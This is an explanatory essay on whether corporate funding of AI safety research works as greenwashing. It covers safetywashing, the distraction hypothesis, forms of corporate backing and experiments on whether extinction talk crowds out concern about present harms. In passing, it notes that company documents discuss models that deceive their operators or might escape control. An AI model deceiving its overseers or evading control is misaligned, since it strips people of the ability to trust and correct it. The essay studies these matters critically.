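# Does corporate backing of AI safety research work as greenwashing that draws attention away from present-day harms?

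## What greenwashing means and what companies fund as AI safety

AI safety research is work on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some of it deals with systems already in use, and some with existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, applies to both. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety researchers and fund research elsewhere.

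Critics think the companies get a public-relations benefit from that money. They argue that while legislators and journalists talk about extinction, the companies avoid questions about present-day harms such as biased decisions, copyright violation, fraud, damage to users' mental health and job loss. Those harms have remedies, several of which would cost the companies money. The critics compare this to greenwashing, and whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on what greenwashing means.

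### Greenwashing

*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) dates the word "greenwashing" to the 1980s. The most useful definition here is from *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011), which says a firm greenwashes when it performs poorly on the environment while communicating positively about its environmental performance. Advertising a good record or staying quiet about a bad one doesn't count.

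So publicity alone doesn't prove greenwashing, and an accuser must also show poor performance. A factory's emissions can be measured, but it is much less clear what to measure at an AI company. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), who are safety researchers themselves, describe AI safety as still poorly defined and inconsistently measured.

A company can greenwash without lying. Delmas and Burbano's example of a greenwashing company is General Electric, which advertised its environmental work, perhaps accurately, in a campaign named "Ecomagination" while it lobbied against new clean-air requirements.

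The marketing firm TerraChoice (2007), in *The "Six Sins of Greenwashing"*, used the term "hidden trade-off" for calling a product green because of one or a few attributes while leaving out others that matter as much or more. The standard example is paper whose label truthfully advertises recycled content but omits the mill's emissions. TerraChoice's teams recorded 1,753 environmental claims on 1,018 products in six large stores. The firm classified 57% of the claims as hidden trade-offs and less than 1% as outright false. It had an interest in a high count because it ran one of the eco-labels it recommended to shoppers. TerraChoice accepted that sellers may emphasize one issue, but objected when they used it to distract from others.

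*Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (Hershcovich, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of greenwashing to AI's energy use rather than its safety. Researchers in language processing had begun to promote "green" AI, meaning efficient AI. But a more efficient model still consumes energy, and growing demand can outweigh the saving. In a random sample of 100 papers from a 2021 conference, Hershcovich and colleagues found that 28 reported how long training had taken and none reported energy consumed or greenhouse gases emitted. They credited the promoters of green AI with good motives, so any misleading impression may have been unintentional.

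The term "greenwashing" tends to imply intent, which matters when the charge is made against AI companies. *Greenwashing not always a fair charge*, in the trade magazine Packaging World, says the word "misleading" also implies that someone meant to mislead. Delmas and Burbano list causes that involve no plan to mislead: optimism, narrow framing of decisions, inertia, and poor communication between the people who write the claims and the people who know the facts. They give the most weight to weak regulation. The US Federal Trade Commission brought 37 cases over environmental marketing in the 1990s, then none until 2009, when it brought five.

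One form of greenwashing that researchers can measure is selective disclosure. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, on the sociology site Work in Progress (2016), describes it as reporting many minor environmental indicators while withholding the consequential ones, and finds that outside scrutiny affects how much companies do it. In the economic model in *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011), a firm decides what to disclose, and an activist may audit it and penalise it for reporting only the good news. More activist pressure deters greenwash in the model, but it also leads some firms to disclose less. Similarly, an AI company that publishes its alignment research and is attacked for saying nothing about jobs might start reporting on jobs, or it might publish less alignment research.

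### From ethics washing to safetywashing

In AI, the accusation was first made about ethics. Technology companies and governments issued many sets of ethical principles in the late 2010s. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) reports a count of 36 prominent documents, two from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics was becoming the new name for industry self-regulation, and credited the phrase "ethics washing" to a talk Chris Marsden gave in May 2018. Wagner's corporate example was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He described a member of its ethics team telling a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, while taking no responsibility for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people was transferred without a legal basis.

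Green defines ethics washing much as Wagner does, as companies adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid rules that would force real concessions. His best evidence comes from insiders. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had four ethicists among its 52 members. He was assigned to draft "red lines" that AI applications should never cross, and industry representatives had them removed. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT, wrote in 2019 that talk of ethical AI served a corporate effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. Other researchers replied that Ochigame had oversimplified and had left out the scholars and activists who used the same language to expose harms. Such testimony can establish what happened in one committee or laboratory, but it is weaker support for a claim about a whole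 industry.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned that critics of ethics washing had begun to trivialise ethics and moral philosophy as such. But van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, thought that lists of principles were open to abuse, because a company can choose the ones that restrict it least. He cited a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on what software engineers did, though he left open whether the result carries over to other settings.

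Two accounts of ethics washing are awkward for today's critics, who say that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as algorithmic bias, because both accounts describe research on bias as a distraction too. Green wrote that companies used technical puzzles "such as algorithmic bias" to move questions of power and profit out of view. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, goes further and treats work on both algorithmic fairness and value alignment as a distraction from legal regulation, and as a substitute for remedies for structural injustice that would be very costly for the technology giants. The two complaints can be reconciled only if the subject of the research doesn't determine whether it is washing. The test would then be whether the research takes the place of a remedy the company would have to pay for.

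The term "safetywashing" came later and from a different group. Scholl (2022) used it as the title of a post on LessWrong, a forum where many participants worry about existential risk. They fear that a developer will label ordinary product work as safety, or set up a safety team and give it no power, and so appear more careful about extinction than it is. To test for safetywashing, Ren and colleagues check whether scores on safety benchmarks merely rise with a model's general ability. In a comment on Scholl's post, one of the creators of X-Risk Sheets recommended them as a remedy. The sheets are a questionnaire in which researchers who say their paper reduces existential risk must explain how. This might just as easily make safetywashing worse, since an ingenious author can connect nearly any paper to existential risk.

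Critics of existential-risk talk have also adopted the word "safetywashing", but with nearly the opposite meaning. They use it to say that talk of safety, and especially of extinction, hides the harm that products do now. Suppose a company's "safety team" spends a year making a chatbot less sexist. Someone worried about extinction may call that safetywashing because it doesn't reduce the catastrophic risk, while someone worried about discrimination will probably call it the company's only real safety work. If the team spent the year on hypothetical superintelligence instead, their judgments would be reversed.

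The two accusations need separate names because a company could be guilty of either without the other. "Safetywashing" fits the complaint that work is presented as progress in safety when it isn't. The claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present-day harms is better called the distraction hypothesis.

### Which harms cost the companies money

Critics differ on which harms are being neglected. The physicist Tobias Osborne names labour, climate and copyright, according to *Focusing on future AI doom lets companies dodge responsibility today, professor says*, a report on his essay by the news aggregator 1001rss. The ethicist Nancy Jecker, in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, worries about misinformation and about biased algorithms that decide on jobs, bank loans and parole. If deflecting attention benefits developers,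 it should benefit them most where a remedy would reduce their income, and these harms differ a great deal in that respect.

Copyright is the clearest case. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The judge had already held that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so Anthropic was paying for how it had obtained the books, not for training on them. A general duty to license training data could cost developers much more.

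Companies lose customers when they restrict minors' use of chatbots to protect them. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat, its main product, for people under 18. Families had sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself.

Liability for bias often falls on companies other than those that sell general-purpose AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations that its automated underwriting model put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment. A company that sells general-purpose AI has less to lose from such cases unless courts or legislators extend liability from the firms that use a system to the firms that made it.

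Developers already want to reduce the energy used per answer because energy is an expense. A limit on total consumption would hurt them, but efficiency gains do not impose one, as Hershcovich and colleagues pointed out. Job loss is tied to the product itself, since much of what the companies sell is the saving of labour. No settlement makes them pay for lost jobs. A tax on automation or a duty to compensate displaced workers would, but it would also undermine the product's main attraction.

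Fraud and misinformation fall in between, because a developer pays for filters and monitoring but the victims bear most of the loss. Remedies for existential risk also cost developers money, and a binding limit on training new models could cost more than any of the cases above. Using warnings about extinction as a distraction would therefore be strange for a company that expects legislators to act on them, but would make much more sense for one that doesn't.

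### Forms of corporate backing

Companies support safety research in several ways, and the ways differ in how much control they leave with the company.

The most direct way a company funds safety research is through an in-house team. Anthropic's research page lists groups for alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and societal impacts. The societal impacts group studies how people use the company's models now, so corporate safety work is not limited to the far future. As the employer, the company decides what its teams work on and what they may publish.

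Companies use grants and fellowships to fund people who are not yet employees. For its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic's fellows programme offered a stipend of $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, and mentoring from the company's researchers. Fellows have more freedom than employees, but their mentors propose the projects.

An industry fund pools money from several donors. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and from philanthropists. Pooling gives each company less control over which projects get grants, but it does little to counter a preference that all the companies share.

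Companies also give outsiders access to models and credits to run them. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credits to researchers who study the responsible deployment of AI. The access is worth more than this small sum because researchers cannot study a closed model without it, and the company can refuse or withdraw it. Outside organisations that test models before release depend on the same permission, however they are funded.

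None of these forms is new. Green describes how technology companies in the 2010s set up ethics teams, jointly founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and paid for research and the field's main conferences. Many of the scholars who took the money did not disclose it. He concluded that funding can change the field without changing what any one scholar writes, by making some voices more prominent. The human rights organisation Access Now left the Partnership in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes.

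### Five claims

"Corporate safety research is greenwashing" combines at least five claims, about motive, substance, public attention, research agendas and law. Some can be true while others are false. A sincere company can produce thin research, as the inattentive firms in Delmas and Burbano's account produce misleading advertisements. Excellent research can still draw attention away from something else, and a company may hope to distract the public and fail. People often use evidence for one claim as if it supported the rest. In particular, an effect that suits a company does not show that the company planned it.

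Wagner's criteria for serious ethics work help assess the claims about substance and law. He asks, among other things, whether independent outsiders have oversight, whether the company explains its decisions, and what happens when a voluntary commitment conflicts with the law. Unlike most questions about motive, these questions have answers that an outsider can check when they are applied to safety work.

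| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: companies promote safety in order to deflect | Internal documents or testimony that tie safety messages to the avoidance of particular rules or costs | Costly safety decisions that nobody outside demanded; leaders who held the same fears before they had money at stake |
| Substance: the safety work is thin | "Safety" results that only track general ability; safety teams that cannot delay a release | Methods that reduce dangerous behaviour in tests by outsiders; releases that a company held back on its safety team's advice |
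| Attention: the public and legislators are distracted | Experiments in which people who read about extinction then care less about present-day harms; falling coverage, funding or legislation on those harms | Concern about both kinds of risk that rises together, or concern about present-day harms that does not move |
| Agenda: companies steer research | Company-funded researchers who avoid topics that independent researchers pursue, above all the effects of products in real use | A similar spread of topics whoever pays; funded work that damages the funder |
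| Law: companies bend rules in their own favour | Bills that follow company drafts, limit liability or displace stricter state laws | Company support for binding duties that would cost the company money, and that continues once a bill is close to passing |

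## The argument that talk of long-term risk serves the companies

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics asked what the companies gained by saying this about their own product. Some accuse the companies of deliberately diverting attention from present-day harms, while others say only that talk of extinction happens to benefit the companies. Replies to the first criticism often don't address the second, so it matters which one each critic is making.

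### The critics' statements

In June 2023 Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, described the extinction narrative as a diversion tactic used by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote in 2024 that technology companies use the subject to look safety-minded and reduce the pressure on them to deal with near-term harms. He thought politicians also used it to cover their own failure to act.

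A 2023 *Nature* editorial said that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It said such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. These effects could occur without anyone planning them. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, and Mhairi Aitken, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, also argued that year that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already under way. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch called for a focus on known problems, such as misinformation and loss of privacy, a position about priorities that doesn't depend on any theory about the companies.

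Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. They criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They say it "conveniently" concentrates on risks that leave present business models alone. The word "conveniently" suggests a motive, but they describe only a fit between an ethical theory and the companies' interests. They take long-term risks seriously but object to the share of attention those risks receive.

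Companies sometimes face a similar complaint when they warn about near-term dangers. In August 2026 dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter that warned of AI-executed cyberattacks and asked governments to fund defences. JB Branch of the watchdog group Public Citizen accused them of hypocrisy, since they had fought regulation for years, and said "the PR machine is now working overtime", according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. Branch alleges a public-relations motive, but because cyberattacks are a near-term danger, his statement is poor support for the theory that companies talk about distant dangers to draw attention away from present harms.

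In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but calls his plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Vice-President JD Vance was more suspicious, saying that so many companies begging for regulation came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The same article also argued, without any claim about motive, that the more Silicon Valley discusses superintelligence, the easier it becomes to overlook the people AI is already hurting. At that point none of the companies that backed Amodei had named a model it would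 delay.

### How a company could gain

Warnings about AI can work as advertising, because saying that a model might help someone build a weapon or might escape control also tells investors and customers that it is very capable. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that sceptics have dismissed executives' warnings on these grounds throughout the AI boom. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* provides some circumstantial evidence. Over a short period in mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned that AI was advancing faster than anyone could control it, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. The timing is suggestive, but companies that publish and release models this often will produce many such coincidences.

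The differences between companies are better evidence, and they count against the advertising theory. The Financial Times counted words about risk, regulation or restrictions in what Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives put out in 2026, and found five in every 1,000 words at Anthropic and 0.6 at OpenAI, as reported in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). If warnings sold models well, OpenAI would be passing up an easy way to sell them. Perhaps warnings only work for a company whose brand is caution, but they may also have seriously harmed Anthropic. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and critics said the company's own warnings had contributed to the ban.

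Amodei's reply to the marketing complaint may be fair, but it doesn't address whether the warnings help to sell the models. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered on their big promises, and that people should say so "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

Warnings about long-term risk also affect whom legislators consult. Many people outside the industry, including statisticians, civil-rights lawyers and rejected applicants, can judge whether a lending model discriminates. Far fewer can say anything useful about a system that nobody has built, and many of those work for the companies. Kak and Myers West, the directors of the AI Now Institute, described such industry dominance at the nine "insight forums" on AI that the US Senate held in late 2023. They said the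 forums "functioned as a stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process. The word "functioned" leaves open whether anyone meant to stall. Their complaint would also hold if the executives had talked only about economic growth, so it doesn't show that talk of extinction got them invited.

The best precedent for shifting blame through talk of safety comes from the car industry. Until Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, the industry talked about safety under the mantra "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how this framing directed attention away from the vehicles, so that manufacturers avoided responsibility for dangerous designs. On the critics' account, AI companies similarly shift responsibility from the products they sell now to systems that don't exist yet and so have no victims who could sue.

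Müller and Spielkamp argue that the risk from superintelligence costs a company nothing in the near term. They reason that profits are safe if superintelligence stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't, because humanity will be extinct. This is true of the risk itself, but remedies such as a binding limit on training would cost the company money.

Calling a harmful product "safe" can also protect it without any mention of the future. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P (2024) gives the case of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that track race or gender. The software has no bugs and hasn't been hacked, so it is safe by the standards of software testing and security. Unless the system explains its decisions, the applicant can't prove anything. Deepak P worries that AI safety could give such systems a "veneer". He is cautious about motive, saying only that big-tech bosses'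 enthusiasm "could be interpreted" as a sign that safety doesn't threaten their dominance. His evidence of an effect on law is thin. He compares the EU AI Act's 2021 draft, which referred to the safety of persons, with a December 2023 press release that referred to safe AI.

### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues turned the popular version of this argument into a formal one so they could test its parts. They don't attribute the whole argument to any one critic.

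1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation; (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; (d) political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

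The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did risk talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not established, since money can go to both kinds of problem |
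| (b) Executives dominate policy | Partly; academics, politicians and others are prominent too | Probably not; executives already had power and resources | It could, but companies in many industries resist regulation |
| (c) Companies frame debate around the future | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if the talk is abstract and plays down current harms |
| (d) Legislators focus on the future | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

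Their argument about causation is strongest for investment. ChatGPT increased both investment and worry about AI, so the two could have risen together without either causing the other. They also usefully compare AI executives with those in tobacco and energy, whose companies dominated debates about their products by playing down the risks. Executives evidently don't need to predict a catastrophe to get a hearing, but predicting one might still help them.

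In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies worry about present harms. They also cite a whistleblowers' complaint that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Neither example weakens the critics' argument much. Google was responding to a scandal already in the news, and a company that wants to choose which risks the public hears about has good reason to restrict what its employees say.

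The evidence on legislators is better. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Present harms clearly stayed on the agenda. But the critics need to show how much more legislators would have done about them if the subject of extinction had never come up, and nobody can observe that.

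Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, which links the effects to distraction. They argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity and that concern about one AI risk may raise concern about others, a possibility researchers have examined in survey experiments. They rely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that search interest in AI ethics and funding for ethics organisations had held up. They concede some trade-offs. Someone worried about today's models may want developers to remove bias from the training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that useless.

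Researchers' concern about AI safety doesn't seem to extend very readily to harms that affect society directly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to help analyse 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics, but only 11% of the safety papers mentioned such harms, against 78% of the ethics papers. This doesn't show that safety papers displaced ethics papers, since ethics research could also have grown, but more slowly.

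Müller and Spielkamp think concern about long-term risk conflicts with concern about present harms because of how longtermists set priorities. A longtermist multiplies the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake, including future ones. A 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives then counts as ten billion deaths, which is more than everyone now alive and outweighs any present harm. This is a good argument against anyone who sets priorities this way. But people can fear extinction without making this calculation, and Swoboda and colleagues say that many who warn of existential risk also care about present harms.

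One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and in 2023 published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The institute has an interest in the paper's conclusion. Readers can check the arguments for themselves, but the paper applies a stricter standard to the critics, requiring proof of causation from them while accepting what it calls "suggestive" evidence that concern spreads.

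Even if Swoboda and colleagues are entirely right, part of the charge survives, because their conclusion is only about distraction. A warning about long-term risk could still serve a company by raising its valuation, without drawing public concern away from bias.

### What the companies publish about safety

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a study for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, provides more direct evidence of how companies frame the subject. The researchers searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and collected the top 25 results for each company. After checking for relevance, they had 75 documents, which they finished collecting by July 2025: 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research pages. They then used critical discourse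 analysis, which involves reading closely for how wording assigns authority and responsibility. Two of the researchers developed a set of codes together, and one of them applied it to every document.

The companies write a fair amount about present harms in these documents, including toxicity, bias and misinformation, as well as about bioweapons and systems that deceive their operators. De and colleagues found that the documents lacked accountability, by which they mean an obligation to explain and justify harm that has actually happened. The companies promise tests, committees and monitoring, and they divide responsibility among themselves, users and governments, but they leave it unclear who would face consequences. Google's policy on prohibited uses places part of the burden on the people who use its models. This resembles the car industry's enthusiasm for educating drivers more than an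 attempt to shift attention to future risks.

The study also bears on why executives become the experts to consult. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people), because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. By this reasoning, the danger of the technology is a reason for the company to build it.

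Google, by contrast, wrote that it would be undemocratic to let companies alone set the standards for some contentious uses. De and colleagues interpret this as another way of building authority, in which Google treats such cases as exceptions and keeps the routine ones for itself. That may be right, but if a company builds authority both by claiming the right to decide and by giving it up, it is hard to imagine a document that would count against the theory. De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise. They didn't study internal documents or audiences, and their method doesn't measure how much of the text concerns future risk.

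*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) covers 424 web articles and 180 publications from OpenAI, and finds that safety and risk dominate both while ethics stays marginal. But the web articles also group topics such as security, governance and transparency under safety, so some of what they call safety may concern present harms.

### Intent and function

A message's intent is what the sender wants it to achieve, and its function, as the critics use the idea, is what it does for the sender. The two often differ. A dentist who recommends a check-up every six months probably believes in check-ups, and also gets paid for them. Proof that Amodei was sincere would refute an accusation like Gebru's if it were made about him, but it would not refute Karpf's, because Karpf already grants that Amodei is sincere. Rebuttals of the plot theory, such as the blogger Scott Alexander's, likewise don't settle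 whether the claim about function is true.

A company's public message can come to serve its interests without anyone planning it. Suppose its staff say many things in public, and the company repeats whichever ones bring in investors, recruits and invitations to testify. After a few years, its public statements will suit its interests, even if everyone involved said what they believed. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a related argument about two essays on artificial general intelligence, attributing their shared features to the writers' structural position rather than to individual choice. It does not claim that the essays persuaded anyone.

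Almost anything a successful company says will benefit it somehow, which is a problem for claims about function. Warnings make its models look powerful, and silence would reassure its customers. If both count as serving the company, the claim that warnings do so explains nothing. A more useful version would predict that a company drops its warnings once they start to cost it money. Anthropic is a partial test, and it was still issuing warnings in September 2026, three months after the ban that critics blamed on those warnings. However, Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public, and that his proposals would hold rivals to practices Anthropic already follows, which is how regulatory capture often begins.

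The distraction argument can serve companies too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday scenarios at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Both companies develop AI models, and strict rules on advanced systems could cost them money. A speaker's interest is a reason to trust their word less and look for other evidence, but not to dismiss the message outright. Dismissing every message that benefits the speaker would mean dismissing Clegg's version of the critics' own argument.

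People who fear extinction from AI can also think the companies' talk about safety is self-serving. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and that their stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do.

### Whether existential risk is real

Whether warnings about human extinction benefit AI companies is a separate question from whether AI could cause it. Some of the people who give these warnings have no company to promote. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His independence makes his warnings more credible, though they could still be wrong.

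The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity, and that the focus on this idea draws attention away from things that matter now. These two claims need different evidence. The first is about what AI systems can do and how they will behave, so facts about corporate incentives cannot establish it. The second partly depends on the first, because calling something a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than it gets. If extinction is a serious possibility, legislators who put it ahead of copyright may have their priorities right, even if the companies profit. If it isn't, even a small loss of attention to present harms is a waste. A critic can say that the warnings serve the companies without taking a position on the risk, but a critic who says that they misdirect the public has to argue that the risk is small, or at least too small to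 justify the attention it receives.

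## Whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms

If talk of extinction distracts people, those who hear it should worry less about biased decisions, fraud or job loss. Researchers can test this by showing people warnings about extinction and then asking what worries them. The critics care at least as much about whether the warnings change what newspapers cover, what foundations fund and which laws legislators pass, but those effects are much harder to test.

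### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose them afterwards to fit the results.

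In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. They came to suspect that this question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its likelihood over the next ten years and its impact if it occurred. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

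Reading the headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3, compared with the control group. If the distraction hypothesis were right, their ratings of immediate risks should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | P | Adjusted P |
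|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases. The other is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, and how seriously to take it depends on the last column.

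A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant, so they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time they test for an effect that doesn't exist. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Even if the headlines had done nothing, 69 tests would produce three or four false alarms on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 97% (1 − 0.95⁶⁹). Researchers adjust P values upward to compensate. The simplest method multiplies each P value by the number of tests, and other methods are less severe.

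After adjustment, the fall in Study 2 has a P value of 0.051, just over the 0.05 threshold. That is barely different from 0.049, so a reader who saw only Study 2 could reasonably suspect some distraction. Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt it, because it tested the same question with more people and found a small increase. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for that increase, which excludes a fall of 0.42.

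The two studies weren't identical, however. Each participant in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while each participant in Study 3 rated all of them, and half of the people in Study 2 were British. A modest effect on some people, or on concern about some harms, is still possible. Participants in Study 3 also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, which is strange because existential risks would include the end of humanity. Perhaps many of them didn't take the question about impact very literally.

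In Study 1, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, and this is the only change in the table that clearly survives adjustment. It fits the idea that concern about one AI risk spreads to others, which Swoboda and colleagues also suggested. But the increase was smaller in Study 3 and didn't survive adjustment, so the evidence that concern spreads is not strong either.

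Participants also started out more worried about immediate risks. In Study 3, they rated AI as more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read.

### How far the result reaches

Five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news. By 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably already seen stories about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of a little more exposure.

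Ratings also don't force people to choose between risks. Someone can give job loss and extinction nine out of ten each, but a reporter who spends the week on one story can't spend it on the other. In the main comparison, participants either read about extinction or read nothing. An extinction story that replaces one about a biased lending model could leave readers less informed about lending, even if reading the extinction story didn't itself change their concern. Hoes and Gilardi collected some measures that do force a choice, including a ranking of risks and a petition, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

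In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes described the finding more cautiously than the article's title does. She said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her word "automatically" is compatible with distraction in other ways, for instance in newsrooms, budgets and legislatures, which the experiments did not measure.

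### The argument about institutions

An institution can neglect a harm that all of its members take seriously, because its hearings and reports can cover only so much. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that this happened in AI governance in 2023. Researchers had documented discrimination, privacy violations, exploited labour and environmental damage, but the British government's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, two of the most prominent international efforts that year, prioritised speculative catastrophes. The paper calls the result a "visibility gap". Mhairi Aitken, one of the twelve researchers, had made a similar complaint in 2023.

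To show what the summits were missing, the researchers reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories. The review is good evidence of a large and varied body of research on present harms. It doesn't measure how much of that research the summits overlooked, because the researchers didn't code the summits' agendas or declarations in the same way.

The summit's programme gives the critics some support. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and job losses. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but if they don't, the critics are right, because no forum is addressing these harms.

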